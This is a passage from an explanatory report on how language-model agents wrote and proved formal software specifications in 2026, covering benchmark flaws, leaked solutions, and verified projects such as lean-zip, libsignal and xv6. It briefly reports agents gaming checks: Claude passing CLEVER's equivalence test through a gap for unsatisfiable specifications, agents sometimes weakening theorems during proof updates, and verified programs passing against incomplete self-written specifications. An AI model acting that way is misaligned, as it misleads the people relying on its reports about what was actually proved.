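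The company was testing its own product, but Lean's kernel checked each proof, so mistakes are more likely in the translation than in the proofs. Tests confirmed 658 of the translated specifications, and reviewers or further checks covered another 171 individually. Agents reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178 and found no errors.

CLEVER has the strictest scoring of these benchmarks. The model writes a specification and proves in Lean that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026; first published as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*) reports results for three agents on CLEVER. GPT-5.4 completed 56 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55, and the open-weight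 Kimi K2.5 completed 35. Claude completed 59 when it could offer several specifications for a problem. The original evaluation used earlier models, other tools and a ten-minute limit, so the gain did not come from agents alone.

### Faulty reference specifications

Flaws in the benchmark caused most of the agents' remaining failures on CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the author had written the condition incorrectly in Lean, most often by using "and" instead of "implies". In the division example, this would turn "if y > 0, then x = q·y + r" into "y > 0 and x = q·y + r". No program can satisfy the second version for every input, because it is false whenever `y` is zero. Two other tasks depend on unsolved mathematical conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture.

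Sosso and colleagues then let the agents prove their programs against their own specifications, and left out four tasks that were impossible for other reasons. Claude succeeded on 151 of the remaining 157 tasks (96.2%), GPT-5.4 on 90.4% and Kimi on 75.2%. Lean checked the proofs, but the agents judged whether a specification was a valid reading of the description. The researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. These figures are therefore less certain than the 59, though probably closer to what the agents can do.

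Faulty specifications can also raise a score. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references, and it succeeded more often when the error had weakened the specification. CLEVER's equivalence test also has a gap, because it treats any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent. Claude passed the test twice this way.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions and judged 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Xie and colleagues tested VeriContest's postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that accepted some wrong outputs. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the value is missing. It accepted the positions −9 and −8. They corrected these postconditions before publishing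 the scores, which makes VeriContest more trustworthy on this point than CLEVER was.

### Leaked solutions

A model's training data may include a benchmark's answers. A memorized proof is still valid, but the model's score then overstates how well it would do on new code. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later, so memorization may have contributed to its score of 49 out of 50 in Verus.

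Serbanuta and colleagues argue that their Lean result is less likely to reflect memorization, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. They concede that the model could remember an invariant from a Verus proof, but call this a hint at most. For programs with loops, such a hint would help substantially, since the invariant is often the hardest part to find. In the one proof they discuss in detail, for a function that reverses the digits of a number, the invariant was essentially the same as in the published Verus proof.

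The agents in that run could also consult each other's finished proofs. Copying between agents does not explain the perfect score, because a second run without that access also proved every theorem. In the second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179.

New tasks are the best protection against leaks. Ganguly and colleagues built a generator that writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translates them into Lean and prompts a language model to propose statements about them. Their system, which resolved every VERINA task, proved only 1,054 of 2,000 such statements with a limit of 30 minutes each. The new theorems are about translated Rust code, in which every addition might overflow and every loop becomes several Lean functions. The generator also deliberately prompts the model for some false statements, so some of the unproved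 ones may be unprovable. The lower success rate therefore does not show that the system had remembered the VERINA answers.

### Programs built from several functions

Nearly all these tasks ask for a single function. In a larger program, the proof of each function relies on the contracts of the functions it calls, and someone has to choose those contracts. Suppose a program finds the greatest common divisor of `x` and `y` by dividing `x` by `y`, replacing the pair with `y` and the remainder `r`, and repeating until the second number is zero. The proof that the loop ends uses the clause 0 ≤ r < y from the division function's contract. The proof that each new pair has the same common divisors as the old one uses the clause x = q·y + r. A model that wrote only the first clause could verify the division function but couldn't prove that the program returns the greatest common divisor.

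There is little evidence on whether models can combine functions well in verified programs. One part of the vericoding benchmark, a set of 4,006 Lean tasks, includes problems with several functions. For example, the model has to write insertion and removal for a heap, a data structure from which the smallest element is always removed first, and prove that removing everything yields a sorted list. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of this part, twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. But Bursuc and colleagues report these results separately because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions, so the higher rate doesn't show that models combine functions well.

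Ganguly and colleagues' system also resolved 597 of 600 verification conditions from NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from existing verification projects. The conditions come from real software, but the result only shows that a model can prove them after people have written the contracts and invariants that divide each program into conditions.

A model that verifies 95% of single functions, with one attempt at each, will verify all of ten independent functions about 60% of the time. An agent can try again, so this estimate may be too low. But the agent may not discover that a contract is too weak until it reaches the function that depends on it, and changing the contract then means proving the earlier function again. Bursuc and colleagues found that success fell as solutions grew longer, even within single exercises.

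Newer benchmarks take their tasks from whole projects. *P³* (2026) introduces Lean4Commit0, in which a model writes code and proofs for libraries from GitHub. Tan describes Dalek Bench, in which a model completes missing proofs in an existing Lean project. The model must work with the project's definitions and lemmas and may not change the trusted specification.

### From exercises to maintained software

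The median VeriContest program has 33 lines of code and the longest has 334, a small fraction of seL4's length. The selection of problems also favours the provers. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point numbers, priority queues or search trees. An agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the first version of most programs and proofs, and human experts stepped in if it had not succeeded after 20 minutes. If 20 more minutes were not enough, they dropped the problem, so a score of 100% covers only problems that the benchmark's creators could already prove.

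Contest problems also come with a clear description, and they never change. None of these scores measures the work of updating a proof when its program changes, which sometimes took a lot of effort in seL4. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of their result will apply to their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

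## Verified software written by AI systems

The longest program in VeriContest has 334 lines. During 2026, several groups had language models verify much larger software, including a compression library, the encryption code of a messaging app and a small operating system. All these projects call their software verified, but their theorems range from stating that the program does not crash to describing everything that may appear on the screen.

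### A compression library in Lean

The zlib library compresses data for web browsers, image files and a great many other programs. In 2026, ten agents working on their own wrote a replacement in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems, in ordinary notation, is this:

If `data` is shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GB), then decompress(compress(`data`, `level`)) = `data`, for every compression level.

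The decompression function can also return an error, so the theorem establishes both that decompression succeeds and that it restores the original bytes.

A round-trip theorem is a convenient specification because it is short and doesn't have to describe the compressed format, but it is rather weak on its own. It would be true even if both functions returned their input without compressing anything. It also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself has produced, so it doesn't establish what `decompress` does with a file from an attacker, which may be something `compress` would never output. lean-zip has further theorems about the compressed format and its checksums.

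In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan tested the library with fuzzers, programs that run other software on enormous numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. It found no memory error in the code compiled from lean-zip in 105,823,818 runs, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

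The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, computing the sum in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reads a file into those 23 bytes as if they had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false length is enough to trigger this. It is the same mistake as in the midpoint function, and every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 contained it.

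The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code uses the length given in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated length of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the machine has and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the length first.

Gopinathan concludes that verification works where people apply it, and cites a 2011 study that found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. The parallel is not exact, because the agent's tools looked mainly for memory errors, and Lean prevents nearly all of those in any program, with or without theorems. The agent itself gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. The round-trip theorem rules out a different error, in which the decompressor returns the wrong data, and a fuzzer that checks for crashes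 would miss it. The 105 million runs are therefore good evidence about Lean as a language but not about the theorem.

### A textbook translated from Rocq to Lean

For most programs, someone has to decide what correct behaviour is. A translation is easier to specify because it should do whatever the original does. The company Theorem used this property to produce specifications automatically. In its *lf-lean* (February 2026), language models translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean and proved that each translation matches its original.

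The company's tool, rocq-dove, reads a Rocq definition and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. A model translates the definition into Lean. Because a Rocq theorem can't refer to Lean code, an existing program converts the translation back into Rocq. The model then proves in Rocq that the converted version is equivalent to the original. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no assumptions. People had to review the generator instead of 1,276 separate specifications.

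The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Two data types are isomorphic if there are functions from each to the other that undo one another. For example, if a textbook and its translation each define a type for the seven days of the week, the functions match Monday with Monday and so on. Two functions are equivalent if matching inputs give matching outputs. Isomorphism is too loose a definition for theorems because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, which makes any two true statements isomorphic. "1 = 1" would then count as a translation of a true statement such as "this compiler is correct". The generated theorems therefore also require the parts of the two statements to correspond.

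Models completed 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. The other 39 included six very hard statements that blocked the rest. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

The project also adds to the limited evidence on whether models can verify code built from many parts. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depends on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem therefore gave the models the translations that had already passed, so each task contained only one new statement. This worked, but the textbook's author had already divided the material into sensible parts. In a new program, making that division is a large share of the work.

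The company claims a speed-up of more than 350 times, based on its estimate that the proofs would have taken people 2.5 years of work. The estimate uses the median rate of past projects, 2,558 verified lines per person-year. The post says that the company applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. Only dividing the 6,000 lines of the textbook's statements by the rate gives about 2.5. The rate also comes from systems such as seL4 and CompCert, whose code is probably harder to verify than textbook definitions, and the 15 hours do not include building rocq-dove. The saving was surely large, but nobody has measured it.

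A correct translation also reproduces the original's mistakes. Theorem expects the approach to extend to optimising and reorganising code, where an older program likewise defines the right behaviour, but a new feature has no older version to compare it with.

Translating C into Rust is a more practical use of the same idea, because C programs have many memory errors that Rust prevents. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) describes R2C2, in which agents help prove in Rocq that a Rust program does only what the original C program allows. Its developers evaluated it on 519 C programs and one larger case. Unlike textbook definitions, these programs print text, allocate memory and call standard libraries, so the developers had to supply models of 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones. The proofs are correct only if those models are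 accurate.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification and no older version that could serve as one, but many have fuzz tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

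A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For the division program, it might look like this:

```
test(data):
    if data has fewer than 8 bytes then stop
    x := the first 4 bytes; y := the next 4 bytes
    if y = 0 then stop
    (q, r) := divide(x, y)
    assert r < y
```

The last line makes the program fail if r < y is false. A fuzzer runs the test on only as many byte strings as it has time for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem covers every input under 64 MB and shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

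RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, which Rocq then checked. The fuzz tests therefore determined most of what the theorems covered, which is why the method could reach 123 libraries without an expert studying each one. Someone still has to check that each specification matches the original test, because Rocq checks only the proof.

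The proofs are about RISC-V machine instructions rather than C. Proving something about C source code requires trusting the compiler and dealing with the many operations whose result the C standard leaves undefined. Machine instructions have a definite meaning, but a proof about them has to follow every register and memory address, which makes it much longer. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million for each library and 750,000 for each entry point.

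If a program can crash, the theorem is false, and the failed proof leads to the cause. Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. RBC-Ukraine lists several:

- A counter that dropped below zero could make a decompressor write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of around 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory.
- One library could read outside its memory after a particular sequence of operations on open files.
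- libexpat, a widely used XML parser, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a program get round a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzers favour short inputs because they can run more of them, so they were unlikely to find the second bug. Claude also repaired the bugs it found and proved the theorems for the repaired code.

The theorems assume that the program has one thread and is statically linked, and that Linux behaves as it does in a model. Each assumption excludes much everyday software. Many servers use several threads. A statically linked program contains its own copy of every library it uses, but most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start and may get a different version from the one in the proof. Nearly all laptops and phones have x86 or Arm processors. The theorems do not cover the x86 version of the same library, because a compiler can introduce an error in one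 version and not the other.

### What "does not crash" omits

If `divide` always returned q = 0 and r = 0, the fuzz test above would still pass on every input, since 0 < y, and the theorem that the test never crashes would be true. If the test also asserted x = q·y + r, using numbers wide enough to avoid overflow, a no-crash theorem would prove that division is correct. How much such a theorem proves therefore depends on the test's assertions, and people mostly write fuzz tests to provoke crashes rather than to specify correct answers.

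Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that measured how often crash-hunting misses errors of this kind. It used 21 logic bugs from the history of four projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule the software should obey, and often the only symptom is a wrong result. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 by reviewing the source code as an agent, and none by helping a fuzzer. When the researchers gave it the rules the code was supposed to obey, it found 20 by review, and the fuzzer found one. Newer Claude models had memorized many of the older bugs, so the rates are probably too high, but memorization is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the results with and without the rules.

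The same code review found new bugs that would let a program do something it should never do and still exit normally. One could let Caliptra, a security component for chips, run unverified firmware. Another could let a local user of macOS take ownership of other files. A program proved never to crash could also send private data to the wrong place or take a year to process a malicious input.

### Signal's encryption library

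A team at Google DeepMind proved a stronger kind of theorem with a method they call AlphaProof Code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, they showed that a compiled version of libsignal, the library that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages, matches a specification of what it should compute.

The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, first defined in Lean what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. The team and the agents then wrote specifications of the library's cryptography, which led to 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect these specifications to the instructions in the binary. During this last stage, the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people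 to review.

This theorem would be false for a library that always returned zero, so it rules out far more errors than a no-crash theorem. It doesn't prove that Signal is safe, although Tom's Hardware draws that conclusion. The binary contained the library with a little surrounding code, running as a Linux process. On a phone, the library is part of a much larger app that stores and displays messages, and a mistake there could expose a message however well the library encrypts it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that someone will solve the mathematical problems that make the encryption hard to break. And unless the specification covers timing, the library's running time might still reveal something about a key.

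### Projects in which people kept control of the specification

The liblzma library unpacks files in the xz format. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about functions in its decoder, each proved in Rocq from the C source. People decided every specification and every change to one, while agents wrote the proofs. The decoder's main function alone took 1,595 agent sessions. The theorems establish that these functions never misuse memory, and that any result they return agrees with a mathematical model. They don't establish that the functions terminate, and they assume that other functions the decoder calls satisfy their contracts. The work uncovered one case, an empty input to an older variant of the format, where the C code's behaviour is undefined.

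The largest theorem about visible behaviour concerns xv6, a small Unix-like operating system written for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers and agents verified its compiled kernel on RISC-V, along with the shell and programs such as `cat` and `grep`. Some of the theorems cover whole sessions, describing what a user may type and what the console must then show. A reader can judge such a theorem without knowing how the kernel manages memory. It can only be true if the kernel, the shell and the programs all work together, which benchmarks of single functions don't test.

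The project took 102 days. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, but the comparison is rough because xv6 is a simpler system and the 102 days are elapsed time, not human effort.

### The size and cost of machine-written proofs

| Project | Subject | Lines of proof and related definitions |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009, by hand | Operating-system kernel | 200,000 |
| lf-lean | 1,276 translated statements | 215,000 |
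| xv6 | Kernel, shell and small programs | 1.6 million |
| libsignal | Encryption library | 6.5 million |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 fuzz tests | 180 million |

People who write proofs by hand try hard to keep them short. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives eight lines of proof for each line of CompCert, somewhat more than Leroy's own count from 2009. lf-lean has about 36 lines of proof for each line of the textbook's statements, partly because the models often found it easier to write a standard definition again than to find and reuse the existing one. The models also discarded most of what they wrote, producing seven million lines to get those 215,000.

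Such totals depend on what one counts. Keles, an engineer who writes about verification, links to Anthropic's report and says its proofs total a billion lines, more than five times Smith's figure. Of the 1.6 million lines for xv6, tools generated 331,166 automatically, including the contents of the binaries. Another 265,349 lines are general enough to use in other projects.

The length of a proof matters less than it used to, because nobody has to read a proof that the proof assistant's kernel has checked. A longer proof still takes more computing time to write and to recheck whenever something changes. People do have to read the theorem and every definition it relies on, and even a short theorem can rely on many. To measure how much must be read, the xv6 researchers used a Rocq command that lists all the definitions a statement depends on. Their main theorem mentions properties proved in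 separation logic, so a careful reader also has to understand some of that logic's definitions.

### Runtime, compiler, hardware and surroundings

lean-zip's first bug came from the runtime, which its theorems take for granted. The compiler is another gap. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the starting position is astronomically large, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returns the entire original. Lean's kernel works with the logical definition, so the kernel made no mistake here. But a user who proves a theorem about a program that calls this function, and then runs the program, is running something slightly different from what the theorem describes.

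One way to close this gap is to verify the binary, as the last few projects did. The security firm Zellic has proved a theorem about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, including the standard C library inside it. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Zellic's Malte Leip (2026) argues that working on binaries greatly reduces what one has to trust, since an error in the compiler no longer matters, and that the same method covers programs written in any language. He believes Zellic's proof is the first published one of its kind for x86, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V.

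R2C2 compares the C and Rust programs in LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both can produce. The proof does not cover the last step, the translation from LLVM IR to machine code.

Attackers can also tamper with the build process that turns source code into a binary. In 2024, someone inserted a backdoor into builds of liblzma, a library whose decoder has since been verified by AI agents. A proof about the C source does not cover code added during the build, but a proof about the finished binary does, because the program it covers includes the added instructions.

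Every project relies on a model of the processor that runs the binary. For SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation's ultimate standard is the official RISC-V model, written in a language called Sail. The Foundation also has to trust the tools that translate this model into Lean. The xv6 researchers used the Sail model too, and ran conformance tests against the results of a reference implementation. DeepMind's agents wrote their own definitions of the Arm instructions. If one of these definitions is wrong, the theorem about libsignal may not hold on a real processor. Testing the definitions against real chips would reveal most such errors, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

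Even an accurate model of the instructions leaves out most of the hardware and software that a program runs on. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, disks fail, and Linux has bugs that the model of Linux doesn't include.

### Keeping proofs up to date

The seL4 project showed how much work it can take to update a proof when the program changes. If agents can do this work, they remove one of the main objections to verification.

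Early signs suggest that AI systems can update proofs when code or specifications change. When Claude repaired a bug in one of the 123 libraries, it also proved the theorem for the repaired version. In the liblzma project, people approved changes to the specifications, and the agents then updated the proofs to match. None of the projects in this section has been through years of new features and redesigns, as seL4 has, because they all date from 2026.

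How a project states its theorems affects how much it has to maintain. A fuzz test usually stays the same when the library it tests changes, so a theorem based on it can stay the same too, and only the proof needs work. rocq-dove can generate a new theorem whenever the original changes. A hand-written specification of what a function computes has to change with the function, and someone has to decide whether each new version is right.

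Proofs about binaries have a smaller trusted base but are harder to maintain. A new version of the compiler may choose different instructions and move every function to a different address, even if the source code hasn't changed. Each new binary then needs its own proof, whereas a proof about the source would still hold. A team can reduce this work by first proving facts about the source and then connecting them to the binary automatically, so that only the connection has to be redone.

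The tools also change. R2C2 runs in Rocq 9.0 and uses two outside libraries, and a new release of any of them may rename a lemma or change how a tactic behaves. These repairs are tedious but suit an agent well, because the theorem should stay the same and the checker shows immediately whether the repair worked. Agents sometimes weaken a theorem, so someone should still compare the theorem statements with the earlier versions after every update.

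### Doubts about the word "verified"

Few sceptics still claim that machines can't write the proofs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) accepts that AI has made formal verification mainstream within a year. But hearing that a system is verified doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people mean many different things by "formally verified" and verified systems still have bugs. "Verified" also means different things in the projects above. One library is proved never to crash on certain inputs, another to restore what it compressed, and a third to compute what a cryptographic specification requires.

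Some companies that sell verification share this concern. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean, and with a couple of short prompts he got 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the firm Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but point out that the model also chose what to describe and which properties to prove. Its proofs are about that description, which may differ from the code, so they don't establish that the code is correct. Runtime Verification earns money by writing such descriptions carefully, so it has a reason to stress the point, but lean-zip's unverified archive parser is an example of the same problem.

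Another objection is that no one can list everything that might go wrong. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a *New York Times* article about start-ups in this field, that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once real people use a program. Testing depends less on such a list. A fuzzer needs only a program to run and some sign that it has failed, and it runs the real runtime and operating system along with the code. So one night of fuzzing found an error in Lean's runtime that no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed. Tolmach and Klaus suggest combining the two methods by using a formal model as a reference for fuzzing, so that the fuzzer can compare the program's answers with the model's and catch wrong results as well as crashes.

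## Writing the specification

A proof assistant checks a program against whatever specification it is given, so if the specification is wrong, a valid proof can certify an incorrect program. A fuzzer that compares a program's answers with a formal model is likewise limited by the quality of the model.

### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a function to sort a list of numbers, and their only postcondition is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers to compare. The proof is trivial, and any proof assistant will accept it.

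One might also require the output to be as long as the input, but then the function can return a list of zeros. The table gives a wrong result that each postcondition allows when the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Postcondition | Wrong result it allows |
|---|---|
| Ordered | the empty list |
| Ordered, same length | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ordered, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| Permutation of the input | 3, 1, 3 |
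| Ordered, and a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation of the input contains each number as many times as the input does. The two clauses in the last row allow only one output for each list, so a program that satisfies them and terminates must sort correctly.

A single wrong symbol can make a specification too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* describes LeetProof, a system that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean. One of its tasks is to decide whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list (for example, 3, 4, 1, 2 is a rotation of 1, 2, 3, 4). A draft postcondition required the list to be such a rotation if the result is true. A program that always returns false satisfies this draft, because the draft places no requirement on a false result. The correct postcondition uses "if and only if", which is written `↔` in Lean instead of `→`.

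A specification can allow several outputs without being too weak. If a shop sorts its orders by date, either of two orders from the same day can come first. If the shop wants them to keep their previous sequence, the specification needs another clause. Otherwise, that clause would only rule out acceptable programs.

### Preconditions that exclude too much

People usually discover early that a postcondition is too strong, because the proof fails and they check the specification. If the sorting function had to return a permutation in which each number is larger than the one before it, no output would be correct for 3, 1, 3, so no program could satisfy the specification.

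A precondition that is too strong makes the proof easier. If the precondition requires the input to be already ordered, a function that returns its input unchanged can be verified as a sorting function. If no list satisfies the precondition, every program is correct, whatever the postcondition. This can happen by accident when two clauses of the precondition contradict each other, and the contradiction can be hard to notice when, for instance, one clause relies on a definition in another file.

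The verifier offers some protection because it requires a proof of the precondition wherever verified code calls the function. A failure to prove it reveals the problem. But if ordinary Python or C code calls the function, nothing checks the precondition, and the theorem doesn't apply to inputs that violate it.

Some restrictions are reasonable as long as users know about them, such as the 1 GB limit in lean-zip's theorem.

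Qian and colleagues' benchmark tests preconditions and postconditions in opposite directions. To count as covered, a required postcondition must follow from what the model wrote, while a required precondition must imply what the model wrote. If the division program should work for every y > 0 and the model writes y > 10, it gets no credit, because y > 0 does not imply y > 10. However, the benchmark matches each required clause with a selection of the model's clauses, so a model that writes y > 0 and adds x < 100 still gets credit for y > 0. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage score doesn't rule out excessive restrictions.

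When models wrote their own specifications and could not repair their programs, 71.0% of the programs verified on average, but only 44.1% verified against a specification that covered every requirement. So more than a third of the verified programs had verified against an incomplete specification. The gap was widest in C, where Claude Sonnet 5 verified 73 of 100 programs but fully covered the requirements for only 30 of them. A C specification also has to state which memory a function may change. Without that clause, a sorting function could order its list correctly, overwrite other memory and still verify.

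Fuller specifications can lower the success rate. When Kimi-K2.7-Code had to list the requirements before writing its Rust specifications, its average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Rewarding a model only for verified programs can therefore favor less complete specifications.

### Five properties of a good specification

These examples concern single functions. To repair a bug in a large project, a programmer often has to change several functions that call many others, and a specification can be wrong in more ways. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) define five properties that a specification for such a repair should have:

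| Property | Meaning | A sorting specification without it |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The precondition excludes no input that the correct code handles | Excludes lists with duplicates |
| Sound | The intended behaviour satisfies the specification | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
| Complete | No faulty program satisfies the specification | Requires only that the output is ordered |
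| Sound axioms | Every assumption about other functions is true, and concerns only functions that the repair leaves alone | Assumes that a comparison function ignores capital letters when it doesn't |
| Faithful | The specification covers all the behaviour that the bug report asks for | Covers the list on the screen when the user also wants the exported file in order |

("Sound" describes the specification here. A soundness bug, by contrast, is an error in the checker.)

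Completeness and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A specification of the function that produces the on-screen list can be complete, in that no faulty version of the function satisfies it, but not cover the exported file. A program could then meet the specification while exporting the file in any order.

Nobody can specify everything that a function in a large project calls, so the specification uses axioms to state the facts that the proof needs about each function the repair doesn't touch. If an axiom is false, the proof may be worthless. The proof may also be worthless if an axiom describes a function that the repair does touch, because that axiom could assume that the bug is gone.

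### Specifications for 500 real bugs

To measure how well models write such specifications, Ma and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports or change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the repair the project adopted and hidden tests that the repair passes. Most repairs are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

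Agents wrote a formal specification for each issue after seeing the adopted repair and the hidden tests. They did this separately for three verifiers: Velvet; Nagini, which checks Python programs with an SMT solver; and plain Lean, with proofs written by a model.

One issue concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which cut off the top of some histograms. The fix has to compute the smallest box that contains every point of the drawing. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each of the four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box that is too large would also satisfy the specification. An axiom also states that an existing function for selecting points returns all of them in one of its modes.

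Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the issues under several conditions. An issue counts as resolved if Claude's repair passes the hidden tests:

| What Claude had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code only | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Also a verifier and a correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

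Having the model write its own specification made no difference, but a correct specification left only about a third as many issues unresolved. The first row is a single run because it involves no verifier.

A correct specification also reveals which functions need to change. When Ma and colleagues told Claude only which functions and files to change, it resolved 88.2% of the issues, so knowing where to make changes accounts for about three of the ten points gained. For 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the verifier, the specification also leaks a detail of the repair that the hidden tests require but the issue doesn't mention. These leaks probably explain little of the gain, since Lean has the fewest and Velvet the most, yet Lean's score rose by more.

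Claude had no trouble verifying its repairs against its own specifications. Requiring a successful verification as well as passing tests lowered the score by an average of just 0.1 points. The specifications themselves were the problem. In a separate experiment, Claude wrote specifications from the issue and the code, and three auditors judged them by the five properties:

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
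|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Not faithful | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Not sound | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Not complete | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Not admissible | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Unsound axioms | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Claude rarely wrote the kind of specification that an empty list would satisfy. It usually described one function well but overlooked others that the issue also concerned. Consistent with this, when Claude knew which functions to change and had to write and verify its own specification, it resolved 89.6% to 92.0% of the issues, compared with 88.2% when it had the same information and no verifier. Its own specifications may therefore help a little once it knows what they must cover, although some of the difference could be chance.

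The auditors also examined the specifications Claude had written while repairing the issues, without seeing whether the repairs had worked. On average, 92.3% of the specifications for unresolved issues failed the audit. So did 50.5% of those for resolved issues, even though Claude's repairs had passed every test and its proofs were valid. The higher rate for unresolved issues doesn't prove that bad specifications led to bad repairs, because hard issues probably cause both.

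### Patches that pass the tests

Ma and colleagues also checked how far the hidden tests can be trusted. For each repair that Claude made without a specification and that passed the tests, an auditor tried to write a new test that this repair fails and the adopted one passes. It succeeded for 134 of the 425 repairs, which lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the 134 as about a quarter of the repairs that passed, but they are about 32% of those repairs and 26.8% of all 500 issues.

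Some of the 134 repairs may still be correct, because an issue may leave some behaviour open and the adopted repair may have settled it arbitrarily. The auditor could also have missed errors in the other 291.

To test whether the specification has to be formal, Ma and colleagues also wrote the same requirements in structured English. With these, Claude resolved 97.8% of the issues, more than with any formal specification, so exact requirements helped it pass the tests even when they weren't formal. Only 80.0% passed the stricter check, compared with 93.6% to 95.0% for the formal versions, and Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that the tests leave. But the stricter check was not the same for both. With structured English, auditors compared the repair with the adopted one and searched for tests on which the two differed. With a formal specification, Claude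 had to verify its program and judges had to agree that the repair matched it. Nobody ran the auditors' search on the formally verified repairs, so it is unclear how many of them would have passed.

All the auditors and judges in these experiments are language models, and Ma and colleagues call the verdicts evidence rather than proof. They tested only one model, which several newer ones have since surpassed.

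### How good are models at this?

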